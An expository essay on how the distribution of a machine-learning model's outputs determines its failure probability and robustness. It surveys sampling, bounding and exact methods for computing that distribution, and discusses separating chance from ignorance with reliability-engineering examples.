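# Why the distribution of a model's outputs matters for reliability and robustness in machine learning

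## Random outputs, failure probability and robustness

In engineering, reliability analysis estimates how likely a structure or machine is to fail. It treats loads, materials and operating conditions as random and calculates how often they combine to give an unacceptable result. Machine-learning models, whose behaviour comes from fitting examples rather than from hand-written rules, now do work in which a failure can cause financial loss or death, and researchers have started to study their probability of failure too. People usually summarise a model's performance with an average, such as its mean error on a test set, but an average does not show how often something goes badly wrong. Finding that out requires the output distribution, which gives the probabilities of the different outputs the model can produce.

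### Where the randomness comes from

Training a neural network adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. After training, the weights are fixed, so the same input always produces the same output. Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks*, write the network as Y = f(X, Θ), with input X and weights Θ, and point out that this expression includes no uncertainty about either X or Y. Any randomness must come from outside the network, and it can enter in several places.

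The obvious source of randomness in a model's output is its input. If the weights are fixed and the input follows a probability distribution (the input distribution), the output is random too, just as the sum of two dice is random even though addition is not. Kofnov and colleagues show this with a small network that sorts iris flowers into three species by sepal length and width. They gave the two measurements known distributions and obtained the complete distribution of the network's score for one species, Setosa.

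Labels, the correct answers recorded in the training data, add another kind of noise. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) explain in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that the description x of a case usually determines only a probability p(y | x) for each possible outcome y. Two patients with identical records can therefore have different outcomes, even though a fixed network gives both the same output. The noise affects the outcomes used to score that output and, because it is also in the training examples, the weights that training produces.

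A model's predictions also depend on which examples happened to be in its training set. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, measured how much this matters on nine chemistry datasets. They trained classifiers on bootstraps of one training set, which are random draws with replacement of as many examples as the set contains. Depending on the dataset, two such classifiers differed in accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average, but they disagreed on the label of 8.0 to 21.8% of the test molecules. On the BACE dataset, where the task is to predict bioactivity, accuracy differed by 1.8 points and the classifiers disagreed on 16.1% of the molecules. Accuracy can stay similar because, with two classes, every changed label turns a right answer wrong or a wrong one right, and if about 9% of molecules go one way and 7% the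 other, the changes nearly cancel. The 16% disagreement still affects a chemist who picks molecules for synthesis from the model's list, because a different training sample could have put different molecules on it.

Even with the data fixed, training depends on a number called the seed, which determines the random choices of initial weights, example order and other details. Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, trained 25 copies of an image generator with the same recipe but different seeds, and drew ten sets of images from each copy. They scored each set by its Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far a set of generated images lies from a set of real ones. The standard deviation of the score was 0.44 between trainings and 0.14 between draws from the same trained network. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final loss of a small language model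 had a standard deviation of 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights did, and 0.0072 when only the order did. Five models per condition are too few to rank the two sources, but either one alone appears to produce most of the spread, so their effects do not simply add up.

Finally, a model may draw random numbers while it answers. An image generator starts from random noise, and a language model usually picks each next piece of text at random, according to probabilities it has computed. Setting the language model's "temperature" to zero makes it take the most probable piece every time, but its outputs can still vary, partly because rounding differs with how a busy server batches and schedules its arithmetic. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran AI agents (language models that carry out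 tasks with software tools) five times on each task, at temperature zero wherever the provider allowed it, and found that agents able to solve a task often failed to do so consistently. For robots, the physical world is another source of variation. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), one trained control policy for a robot arm succeeded on 7 of 10 object placements, and on 2 of 10 when the experimenters repeated the test six days later.

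An output distribution can therefore be interpreted only if we know what varied and what stayed fixed. For the image generator, the relevant spread is 0.14 for someone drawing images from a single downloaded network and 0.44 for someone comparing training recipes. Drawing ten times as many images from one network shrinks the 0.14 by a factor of about 3.2 but leaves the 0.44 unchanged. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), where only the training seed changed and the model always took the most probable next word, the variance between trainings was roughly twice as large as the sampling error that researchers usually quote.

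A remedy also has to match the source of the variation. Prastalo and Jablonka tested averaging five networks trained on the same data with different seeds, along with two other methods that don't change the data. These methods raised the rate of changed labels on some datasets and lowered it on others. Averaging five networks, each trained on a different bootstrap sample, cut the rate by 40 to 54% on every dataset.

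### From a distribution to a failure probability

When the output is a single number Y, its cumulative distribution function (CDF) holds the whole distribution in one curve. For each value y, the CDF is the probability that the output is at most y, so the curve climbs from 0 towards 1 as y grows. Suppose the weights are fixed and the input has probability density φ, a function whose integral over any region is the probability that the input falls there. Then

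$$F(y) = P(Y \le y) = \int_{\{x:\, f(x) \le y\}} \varphi(x)\, dx .$$

The probability that the output is at most y is the total probability of the inputs that lead to such an output. Methods for computing it range from plain sampling to exact integration.

Reading the CDF in the other direction, from probability to value, gives quantiles. The 1% quantile of a continuous output is the value that the output is at or below with probability 1%. The tails are the rare, extreme parts of the distribution, where the CDF is close to 0 or 1, and most serious failures lie there.

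Failure needs a definition before it can have a probability. Structural engineers use a performance function g, also known as a limit state function, which is positive where the system does its job and zero or negative where it fails. For a beam, g could be strength minus load. For a classifier a natural choice is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any wrong class, and for a model that recommends a drug dose it might be the largest tolerable error minus the actual one. The failure probability, in the form that *Meta-models for structural reliability and uncertainty quantification* (2012) gives it, is the integral of the input density over the failure region:

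$$P_f = P\big(g(X) \le 0\big) = \int_{\{x:\, g(x) \le 0\}} \varphi(x)\, dx .$$

*Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) uses the same integral. The sign is only a convention, and *Buffered environmental contours* (2019) reverses it, defining failure as g above zero, so it is worth checking before comparing formulas. The integral is hard to compute because the boundary between success and failure is only implicit in the model, although one can evaluate g at any chosen input. The integral also has as many dimensions as there are uncertain inputs, which for an image can be thousands.

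The failure probability P_f is itself a kind of average. *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design for structural reliability analysis* (2020) writes it as the expected value of an indicator that equals 1 when g(X) ≤ 0 and 0 otherwise. If any wrong answer counts as a failure, one minus a classifier's test accuracy estimates P_f for inputs like those in the test set. Accuracy is inadequate when only some errors matter, or when the inputs in use differ from the test inputs. A mean error or mean margin has a more basic limitation, because it averages the size of the result and ignores the failure threshold.

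A small calculation makes the point. Call g(X) the safety margin, so that the failure probability is the CDF of the margin at zero. Two models both have an average margin of 3, and for both the margin follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Model A's margin has a standard deviation of 1 and model B's has one of 1.5. Zero then lies three standard deviations below the average for A, and two below it for B:

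| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average margin | 3 | 3 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1% quantile of the margin | 0.67 | −0.49 |
| Failure probability | 0.00135 | 0.0228 |

B fails about 17 times as often as A, a difference that can't be seen from the average margin. In 10,000 uses, A would fail 13 or 14 times on average and B about 228 times. To match A's failure probability without reducing its own spread, B would need an average margin of 4.5. The exact figures depend on the assumption that both distributions are normal, which is hardest to check in the tail, where the failures occur.

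### Reliability and two kinds of robustness

Electropedia's *reliability, &lt;measure&gt;* (2015), an entry in the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines reliability as the probability that an item performs as required over a time interval, under given conditions. Another entry, Electropedia's *reliability* (2015), allows units other than hours, such as operating cycles or distance run. For a model that answers separate queries, the natural unit is the query, and reliability per query is 1 − P_f. The gap between models A and B widens over longer runs. If failures are independent, A gets through 100 uses without a failure with probability 0.87, and B with probability 0.10.

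The classical definition depends heavily on the words "under given conditions". Rabanser and colleagues list three assumptions behind it: a clear notion of failure, a known distribution of demands on the system, and a bounded set of operating conditions. They argue that current AI agents meet none of these, since an agent may encounter any web page or instruction and may reach a correct result in an unsafe way. A classifier that inspects one product on one factory line comes much closer to meeting all three.

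Robustness is a looser term than failure probability. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, adopts a broad definition, the ability to maintain performance under a variety of circumstances, and extends the goal to uses that nobody anticipated. Unanticipated uses have no distribution to integrate over, so their failure probability can't be computed. Machine-learning researchers mostly study a narrower question, how a small disturbance to the input affects a prediction.

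Worst-case robustness, which the literature also calls adversarial robustness, is a yes-or-no property. A prediction has it if no disturbance within a stated limit makes the prediction wrong. Probabilistic robustness is a number between 0 and 1. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, defines it for an input x and a limit γ as

$$PR(x,\gamma) = P\big(f(X') = f(x)\big),$$

where X′ is a randomly disturbed copy of x, from a stated distribution of disturbances no larger than γ. The formula compares the new prediction with the old one and leaves the truth out, so a classifier that gives every image the same label scores a perfect 1. The sensible course is to apply it where the original prediction is right. Probabilistic robustness is then the probability that a correct prediction stays correct under random disturbances from the stated distribution. Zhao also gives a global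 version, the average of PR over all the inputs that the model meets, and notes that some researchers call this average "reliability". It is a narrower thing than the engineers' reliability, because it measures stability under disturbance and does not count predictions that were wrong to begin with.

If a model's input is a single number that can be disturbed by up to 0.1 in either direction, and the model goes wrong only when the disturbance is between 0.099 and 0.1, the prediction is not robust in the worst case. Its probabilistic robustness is 0.995 if all disturbances within the limit are equally likely, and about 0.99995 if they follow a bell curve around zero with standard deviation 0.03, cut off at the limit. The difference comes entirely from the distribution of disturbances, since the model is the same. Worst-case robustness guarantees a probabilistic robustness of 1 for every distribution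 that stays within the limit, but high probabilistic robustness does not guarantee worst-case robustness. According to *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026), for example, earlier work found that training on randomly disturbed inputs improves probabilistic robustness but leaves worst-case robustness near zero.

Whether to require worst-case robustness or only a low probability of failure depends on where the disturbances come from. An attacker searches for the rare disturbances that cause failure, so their low probability offers no protection. Zhao therefore assigns worst-case robustness to security, and argues that in benign settings it is enough to keep the risk below an acceptable threshold. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes training against worst-case disturbances as overly conservative, and proposes robustness to most disturbances as a middle course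 between average-case and worst-case training. That seems right for sensor noise or weather, but it requires knowing the distribution of the disturbances reasonably well, which worst-case robustness does not.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

All the probabilities so far describe variation from some stated source. A person can also be unsure because they lack knowledge, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference with heads and tails. Before a coin flip, even the best model of the coin can give only probabilities for the two sides. This uncertainty is called aleatoric. It comes from chance variation, and more knowledge of the kind under consideration would not remove it. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure whether the word "kichwa" means head or tail, but a dictionary would settle the question. This second kind of uncertainty is called epistemic. It comes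 from lack of knowledge, for instance about which model is right or what values its parameters should have.

A single failure probability can involve both chance and uncertainty about the estimate. Model B's failure probability of 0.0228 reflects only chance if the average of 3 and the standard deviation of 1.5 are known. If a tester had estimated them from twenty trials, the 0.0228 would also be uncertain. Further trials would reduce that uncertainty without making the model fail less often.

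## Computing the output distribution from random inputs

Most neural networks alternate between computing weighted sums of their inputs and passing each sum through a fixed function called an activation. A popular activation is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A single ReLU is enough to show how a random input produces an output distribution.

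Let the input X be uniform on [0, 1], meaning that all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, and let the network compute Y = max(0, 2X − 1). Whenever X is at most 0.5 the output is 0, so half of the probability sits on that single value. For any y from 0 to 1, the output is at most y exactly when X is at most (1 + y)/2, so

$$F(y) = P(Y \le y) = \frac{1+y}{2}, \qquad 0 \le y \le 1 .$$

If an output above 0.9 counts as a failure, the failure probability is 1 − F(0.9) = 0.05. Nobody can solve f(x) ≤ y by hand for a network with thousands of neurons, so researchers sample, approximate, compute bounds, or have a computer do the exact calculation region by region.

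### Monte Carlo sampling

Monte Carlo sampling needs no algebra. One draws N inputs from the input distribution, runs the network on each, and takes the share of outputs at or below y as an estimate of F(y). If the true probability is p, the standard error of the estimate (its standard deviation over repeated experiments) is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}} .$$

For the failure probability of 0.05, a thousand draws give a standard error of 0.0069 and a hundred thousand give 0.00069. Each extra decimal place of precision requires a hundred times as many draws. Thompson and McCrory (2026), in *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons*, measured how the error falls on a small network that predicts the state of health of lithium-ion cells, for which they had exact answers. Between a thousand and a million draws, the error in the mean output fell from 0.0022 to 0.000068, a factor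 of 32, which is close to the expected factor of 31.6, the square root of a thousand.

The formula doesn't depend on the number of inputs or layers, and sampling doesn't require access to the network's weights. In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) applied sampling to a classifier of handwritten digits with 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 neurons. They added normally distributed noise to the inputs and estimated the 95th percentile of the mean squared error over the test set. Because this error is averaged over the test set, noise could cause large errors on a few digits without changing the percentile much.

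By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, the largest gap between the CDF estimated from N draws and the true CDF exceeds ε with probability at most 2exp(−2Nε²). With 100 million draws, the whole estimated curve lies within 0.00014 of the true one with probability at least 95%.

Random sampling is inefficient for measuring rare failures. Estimating a probability of one in a million to within about 10% takes roughly 100 million draws, although specialised sampling methods can greatly reduce that number.

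### Following the mean and variance

Instead of sampling, an analyst can follow a few summary numbers through the network, usually the mean and variance. A weighted sum of jointly normal inputs is again normal, and its mean and variance follow directly from the weights. The ReLU takes more work. If the number W entering it is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the mean coming out is

$$E[\max(0,W)] = \sigma\, q\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right) + \mu\, \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

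where q and Φ are the density and the CDF of the standard normal distribution. For μ = 0 and σ = 1 this gives about 0.40. Thompson and McCrory derived a matching formula for how two ReLU outputs vary together, and so obtained the exact output mean and variance of any ReLU network with one hidden layer and normal inputs. A second hidden layer breaks the calculation, because the numbers that reach it are no longer normal. The usual remedy is to treat them as normal anyway.

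Even an exact mean and variance leave the shape of the distribution open. In the hand-worked example, Y has mean 0.25 and standard deviation 0.323. A normal curve with the same two numbers gives quite different probabilities:

| Event | True probability | Normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Y below 0 | 0 | 0.219 |
| Y exactly 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Y above 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.022 |
| Y above 1 | 0 | 0.010 |

The normal curve gives a failure probability less than half the true value, and nearly half of that estimate comes from values above 1, which the output cannot take.

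The same thing happens in trained networks. *Piecewise Linear Transformation* (Krapf, Hagn and colleagues, 2024) compared several approximate methods with very large Monte Carlo runs on 13 public datasets. The measure was the L1 distance between densities, which in theory runs from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions that don't overlap. Half this distance is the largest error in the probability of any event. A method that treats each neuron's output as an independent normal variable scored between 0.52 and 1.86, depending on the dataset. Independence is a poor assumption because neurons in one layer all respond to the same inputs.

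Other work supports these approximations. Diamzon and Venturi (2025), in *Uncertainty propagation in feed-forward neural network models*, replaced the activations with suitable straight lines and still got accurate output statistics under large disturbances. Their networks used the leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers without setting them to zero, so probability doesn't collect at one value as it does in the example. Petersen, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification via Stable Distribution Propagation*, also defend replacing the network locally with a linear function, and show that for ReLUs this is optimal in total variation, which is half the L1 distance.

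The shape of the output distribution depends heavily on how often the noise moves an input across a kink. If X in the example were normal with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.05, the kink at 0.5 would be six standard deviations from the mean, and the output would be practically normal.

Using more statistics than the mean and variance can capture more of the distribution's shape. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) track cumulants, a series of statistics that starts with the mean and variance. For a normal distribution, all the later cumulants are zero. They proved that, at a fixed depth and a small enough error, their method is more efficient than sampling by a factor that grows with the network's width. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the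 arithmetic. All these networks had random, untrained weights. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the method relies on random weights because training can make particular departures from a normal distribution important. The method also often takes longer to run than sampling.

### Enclosing the network between straight lines

A moment approximation comes with no indication of how wrong it is. Bounds do better in this respect, and the example shows the idea. For every X in [0, 1],

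$$2X - 1 \;\le\; Y \;\le\; X .$$

The lower line exceeds 0.9 with probability 0.05 and the upper line with probability 0.10, so the failure probability lies between 0.05 and 0.10. The true probability is at the lower end, but we don't need to know that to be sure of the interval.

Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, turned this into a method for image classifiers. Programs for checking worst-case robustness already computed such lines for the margin g, the score of the predicted class minus the score of a rival. The lines hold for every image in which no pixel has moved by more than ε. Weng and colleagues added the probability. If the lower line has slopes A and takes the value m > 0 at the undisturbed image, and the pixel disturbances are independent, symmetric and no larger than ε, then Hoeffding's inequality gives

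$$P\big(g(X) > 0\big) \;\ge\; 1 - \exp\!\left(-\frac{m^2}{2\varepsilon^2 \sum_i A_i^2}\right).$$

Worst-case robustness requires a larger m, one that exceeds ε times the sum of all the |A_i|, because an attacker can push every pixel in the harmful direction, whereas random disturbances partly cancel. With 784 equally weighted pixels and a required probability of 99.99%, the formula would allow disturbances 6.5 times as large as the worst-case condition does, if the lines stayed where they were.

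A larger ε takes in more kinks and pushes the lines apart, so the real gains were smaller. For a digit classifier with two layers of 20 neurons, the largest disturbance that Weng and colleagues could certify rose by 78.9%. For a network with five layers of 2,048 neurons, trained on the small colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset, it rose by 15.8% with their better way of fitting lines and by 1.6% with the simpler one. On that network, lowering the required probability from 99.99% to 5% raised the certified limit only from 0.00264 to 0.00265, because almost all of the remaining slack came from the lines.

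Normal noise is unbounded, so it can leave the region where the linear bounds hold. Weng and colleagues set the limit at three standard deviations, which contains a single normal variable 99.7% of the time. But for 784 independent pixels, the chance that all of them stay within that limit is only about 12%, so the result for normal noise is not a strict guarantee. *Where Does a Logistic Risk Model Fail?* (2026) uses the same kind of bounds to certify a neural statistical test, but accounts for the chance that they fail. It allows a probability of 0.025 that a bound fails at one or more of 3,200 units and another 0.025 for the final bound, which leaves a proven probability of at least 0.95.

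### Exact calculation, region by region

For a given input, each ReLU is either on or off. Across inputs that share the same on-off pattern, the network is a linear function plus a constant. These inputs form a polytope, a region with flat sides, such as an interval in one dimension or a polygon in two. The example has two polytopes, [0, 0.5] and [0.5, 1].

Krapf and colleagues used this structure to compute a network's output density from its input density. They cut the polytopes into small simplices (triangles, or their counterparts in other dimensions), treated the input density as constant on each one, and added each simplex's probability to the output bin to which the network maps its centre. The resulting histogram approaches the true density as the simplices shrink. Its L1 distance from the Monte Carlo reference ranged from 0.012 to 0.304 and was the lowest of the four methods on every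 dataset.

Kofnov and colleagues compute the CDF instead. To find F(y), they keep only the part of each polytope where the output is at most y. The output is linear there, so the cut is flat and the remaining part is also a polytope. They divide it into simplices, integrate the input density over each one with an exact formula for polynomials, and add up the results. In the example, with y = 0.9, the first interval contributes 0.5 and the second, cut off at 0.95, contributes 0.45, which gives the correct value of F(0.9), 0.95. They checked the method on their iris network, which has three layers of 12 neurons, and the computed CDF coincided with one estimated from 100,000 random draws.

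The calculation is exact if the input density is piecewise polynomial. For other densities φ, such as a Gaussian, Kofnov and colleagues bound φ below by φ_L and above by φ_U, both of which are constant on each of many small simplices.

Networks with curved activations, such as the S-shaped tanh, need a second enclosure. Kofnov and colleagues divide the curve into segments that bend in only one direction. Where the curve bends upwards, its chords lie above it and its tangents below, and the reverse holds where it bends downwards. These chords and tangents form broken lines above and below the curve, which can be written as sums of ReLUs. Replacing every activation in this way produces a ReLU network f_U that never falls below the original and another, f_L, that never rises above it. A neuron with a negative weight must contribute its lower version to the upper network. With ten segments for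 each bend of the curve, the original iris network and its two bounds were nearly indistinguishable.

The upper network has larger outputs, so it stays at or below y for fewer inputs and supplies the lower bound on the CDF:

$$\int_{\{x:\, f_U(x) \le y\}} \varphi_L(x)\, dx \;\;\le\;\; F(y) \;\;\le\;\; \int_{\{x:\, f_L(x) \le y\}} \varphi_U(x)\, dx .$$

Finer segments and smaller simplices bring the upper and lower bounds closer together wherever F is continuous, but the bounds can be far apart near a jump. If the upper network in the example were 0.01 too high near the jump at zero, the bounds would differ by at least 0.5 for all y between 0 and 0.01, which is too much to be useful for a failure threshold in that range. The guarantee also applies only to inputs inside a chosen box, so anyone who cuts off the tails of a normal distribution has to add their probability to the error.

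### What the bounds add to sampling

Kofnov and colleagues tested their bounds on three small, well-known datasets. For Diabetes, they trained a ReLU network with layers of 32, 16 and 8 neurons and added normal noise to one measurement of each of 73 test patients. For Iris and Wine, they reused the trained networks of Krapf and colleagues. They deleted 25% or 50% of the test data and described each gap by a distribution built from 50 plausible substitutes. At each point of a grid of output values, they then checked whether two other estimates lay between their bounds, one from 100 million Monte Carlo draws and one from the histogram method. A selection of the results:

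| Test | Uncertain inputs | Mean gap between bounds | Grid points | Monte Carlo outside | Histogram method outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 1 | 0.013 | 20 | 7 | 18 |
| Iris, 25% deleted | 1 | 0.010 | 8,000 | 1,093 | 1,604 |
| Iris, 50% deleted | 3 | 0.069 | 8,000 | 779 | 1,150 |
| Wine, 25% deleted | 3 | 0.00008 | 8,000 | 1,324 | 2,516 |
| Wine, 50% deleted | 1 | 0.076 | 8,000 | 757 | 1,027 |

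The CDF estimated from 100 million draws falls outside the bounds at a third of the Diabetes grid points, mostly because the bounds are so tight. The misses must be tiny, since with that many draws the whole sampled curve is very probably within 0.00014 of the truth. Even a failure probability of one in 100,000 would have a standard error of only about 3% of its value. Kofnov and colleagues point out that their bounds almost touch where the CDF is flat, so the slightest error there falls outside them.

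About 41,000 draws give a band around the whole Diabetes curve that is as narrow as the average gap between the bounds and has a 95% probability of being correct. With 162,000 draws, the chance that the band is wrong falls to one in a million. The exact bounds remove that chance entirely, which is useful in a formal safety proof, but I expect sampling to be enough for most decisions about networks of this size.

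The histogram method's errors could matter more, because they come from the size of its cells and don't average out. On Iris and Wine its L1 distances were between 0.023 and 0.043, so the probability of an event could be off by 0.01 or 0.02. That would be serious for a failure probability near 1%, though harmless for a probability near one half. The guaranteed bounds have a similar limitation where they are wide. With a gap of 0.076, they cannot establish that failures occur less than 1% of the time unless the gap is much smaller at the failure threshold.

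### Why the cost grows, and what scales further

For a network with d uncertain inputs and L layers of at most w neurons, the number of polytopes can grow in proportion to

$$w^{\,dL} .$$

With w = 32 and L = 3, a network has at most about 33,000 regions for one uncertain input and 35 trillion for three. For a digit image with 784 uncertain pixels, the limit is a number with more than 3,500 digits. Trained networks usually have far fewer regions, but this growth explains why Kofnov and colleagues let at most three inputs vary in these tests and leave larger networks to future work. Other methods face the same difficulty. In *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025) note that finding the set of inputs that lead to a given kind of output is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a class of counting problems with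 no known efficient solution. They instead use randomised decision trees to find approximate regions with a statistical guarantee.

One way to reduce computation is to bound a single probability instead of computing the full CDF, refining only the regions where the result is still uncertain. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) sample near the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, use the samples to divide the input space with regression trees, and obtain a guaranteed range for the probability of a safe output.

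*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits neurons instead of inputs. It starts from linear bounds like those of PROVEN, picks a ReLU that could be on or off, and treats the two cases separately. In the example, one split makes both halves exactly linear, and the interval from 0.05 to 0.10 shrinks to the single value 0.05. The method repeats this until the bounds show whether the probability reaches a required level, here 0.95. Wang and Tsiotras prove that for ReLU networks the procedure always finishes with the right answer.

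Splitting neurons helps most when there are many inputs. On digit classifiers with six hidden layers of 256 neurons, Wang and Tsiotras's neuron-splitting method settled every test case, in about six seconds on average. PROVEN and a method that splits the input space each settled 23% within the two-minute limit. With ten layers of 1,024 neurons, the neuron-splitting method's success rate fell to 57%, and on the hardest CIFAR-10 network its better variant settled 33% of cases. On a benchmark with only five inputs, the input-splitting method settled 92% of cases, compared with 48% for neuron splitting.

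With many inputs, these answers are estimates, because even the probability of a single branch is slow to compute exactly. Wang and Tsiotras estimated it by Monte Carlo, and nearly all their certificates hold with a confidence above 99.99%. In easy cases, direct sampling can reach the same confidence with little computation. If 180 randomly disturbed copies of an image all keep the right label, one can reject, at that confidence level, the hypothesis that the true probability is below 0.95, because 0.95 to the power 180 is less than 0.0001. More samples are needed when the true probability is close to 0.95, but each requires only one run of the network. The splitting method has a clear advantage when the branch probabilities can be calculated exactly, but that advantage mostly disappears for large images.

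### The network itself may be wrong

Kofnov and colleagues write that epistemic uncertainty matters less than aleatoric uncertainty for neural networks. They say this after citing the universal approximation theorem, by which a large enough network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training on a limited set of noisy examples will find them. The chemistry classifiers whose labels changed with the training sample suggest that training often fails to find them.

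In the one-neuron example, suppose the true relation is max(0, 2X − 0.9), but training has produced max(0, 2X − 1). The true quantity exceeds 0.9 with probability 0.10, twice the 0.05 computed from the network. The exact method would make no error in returning 0.05, because it computes the output distribution of the fitted function. Likewise, the Diabetes curves show how a prediction would vary if one measurement were noisy, not the range of outcomes a patient might have.

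Other researchers are more careful about this point. Krapf and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that their output distribution is only as good as the network they are given. Thompson and McCrory deliberately leave out the uncertainty from training, and argue that analyzing a fixed model is still useful for testing it from outside and finding out which inputs matter most. It seems right to read all of these results that way, including those of Kofnov and colleagues.

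Adams and Venturi (2026) extend the calculation to uncertain weights in *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models*. They let the inputs and weights vary together and derive approximate formulas for the output's mean and covariance. They then feed the output back in as the next input to follow the uncertainty through simulations of chaotic systems. Their method needs a probability distribution for the weights, but training a network once in the ordinary way gives only a single value for each weight.

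## Chance and ignorance in a failure probability

A probability distribution over a trained network's weights describes ignorance of the right values, not chance. Structural engineers face similar ignorance when they calculate the probability that a load will exceed a structure's strength, because they have to estimate the distributions of both from a limited number of tests. Their methods apply equally to a machine-learning model whose input distribution is estimated from a sample.

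### A failure probability that is itself uncertain

Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, use a structure with resistance X₁ and load X₂, which are independent and normally distributed. The performance function g = X₁ − X₂ is then normal too, so

$$P_f = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}\right).$$

With means of 50 and 20 and standard deviations of 10 and 4, the margin has a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of about 10.8. Zero is 2.79 standard deviations below that mean, so the failure probability is 0.00267.

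Like model B's 0.0228, this figure reflects only chance if the parameters behind it are known. Let θ stand for those parameters, here two means and two standard deviations (in this section θ never means a network's weights). The failure probability is then a function of θ:

$$P(\theta) = \int_{\{x:\, g(x)\le 0\}} \varphi(x\mid\theta)\,dx .$$

Suppose the tests show only that the mean resistance lies between 45 and 55. The failure probability is 0.010 if the mean is 45 and 0.0006 if it is 55, so an uncertainty of 10% either way in this one mean produces a 17-fold range in the failure probability.

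Li and colleagues also give ranges for the other three parameters. Varying one at a time and keeping the rest at their central values gives:

| Uncertain parameter | Range | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Mean resistance | 45 to 55 | 0.0006 to 0.010 |
| Mean load | 18 to 22 | 0.0015 to 0.0047 |
| Standard deviation of resistance | 9 to 11 | 0.0012 to 0.0052 |
| Standard deviation of load | 3 to 5 | 0.0020 to 0.0036 |

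Better knowledge of how much the load varies would hardly help here, even though that parameter has the largest range relative to its size.

The performance function can be uncertain as well. *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design for structural reliability analysis* writes it as g(x, E), where E stands for whatever the analyst does not know. A classifier's performance function is also uncertain if failure means a wrong answer, since a tester knows the right answers only for labelled cases.

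### Who decides what counts as chance

Some uncertainties are not obviously epistemic or aleatory. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, propose a pragmatic rule that calls an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory otherwise. Chabridon (2020), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Management in Rare Event Probability Estimation*, takes this to mean that the category depends more on the analyst's choice than on nature.

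Suppose the structure's steel comes in batches. Resistance varies within a batch with a standard deviation of 8, and the batch averages vary around 50 with a standard deviation of 6. The overall standard deviation is still 10. An engineer writing a rule for all future structures can't test steel that nobody has made yet, so both variations count as chance and the failure probability is 0.00267. An engineer with one batch in the yard could test it, so uncertainty about its average counts as ignorance. For the central 95% of possible batch averages, P(θ) ranges from 0.0000015 to 0.021. The average of P(θ) over all batches is still 0.00267.

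A training seed is likewise a source of chance for someone about to train a network. After training, the network has one definite failure probability for a given input distribution, and any uncertainty about that probability is ignorance, which testing can reduce.

The amount of epistemic uncertainty depends on the model, because the model determines which uncertainties count as epistemic. A panel on earthquake hazard gives an example in *Treatment of Uncertainty*, from the National Academies Press. For a site in the eastern United States, one analyst might treat earthquakes as random in place and time, while another might assign them to particular faults in unknown locations. Both would calculate about the same mean hazard, but the second would report much more epistemic uncertainty and so a wider spread of percentiles. The panel objects that a decision based on a percentile would then depend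 on an essentially arbitrary choice of model.

The objection is sound, and it also applies to the steel, where 0.021 is a percentile for the second engineer and has no meaning for the first. But the distinction is still useful. Li and colleagues argue that chance and ignorance need separate models because mixing them can bias an analysis and lead people to misread its results. They criticise studies that use new measurements to update the distribution of X directly instead of updating θ, because this produces a single failure probability in which nobody can tell natural variation from prior belief. From the figure 0.00267 alone, the second engineer could not tell that testing the batch could change the answer by a factor of thousands.

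### Probability boxes

Li and colleagues compare three ways of representing ignorance about θ. The simplest is a probability box, or p-box, which is a lower and an upper CDF that bound the true one. A parametric p-box assumes a family of distributions, such as the normal, and needs an interval for each parameter. A distribution-free p-box needs only the two bounding curves and allows any CDF between them, including some that make no physical sense.

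Either kind of box gives an interval for the failure probability. With all four parameters varying within the ranges in the table above, Li and colleagues obtained 0.000054 to 0.0276 from the parametric box and 0.000043 to 0.0297 from the distribution-free one. The parametric interval is slightly too narrow because they took the smallest and largest values from a million random parameter combinations. Failure is most likely when the mean resistance is at its lowest and the other three parameters are at their highest, and the formula then gives 0.0285. With the opposite extremes, it gives 0.000048. The error is harmless here, but an upper bound that is too low understates the risk, and few real problems have a formula to check it against.

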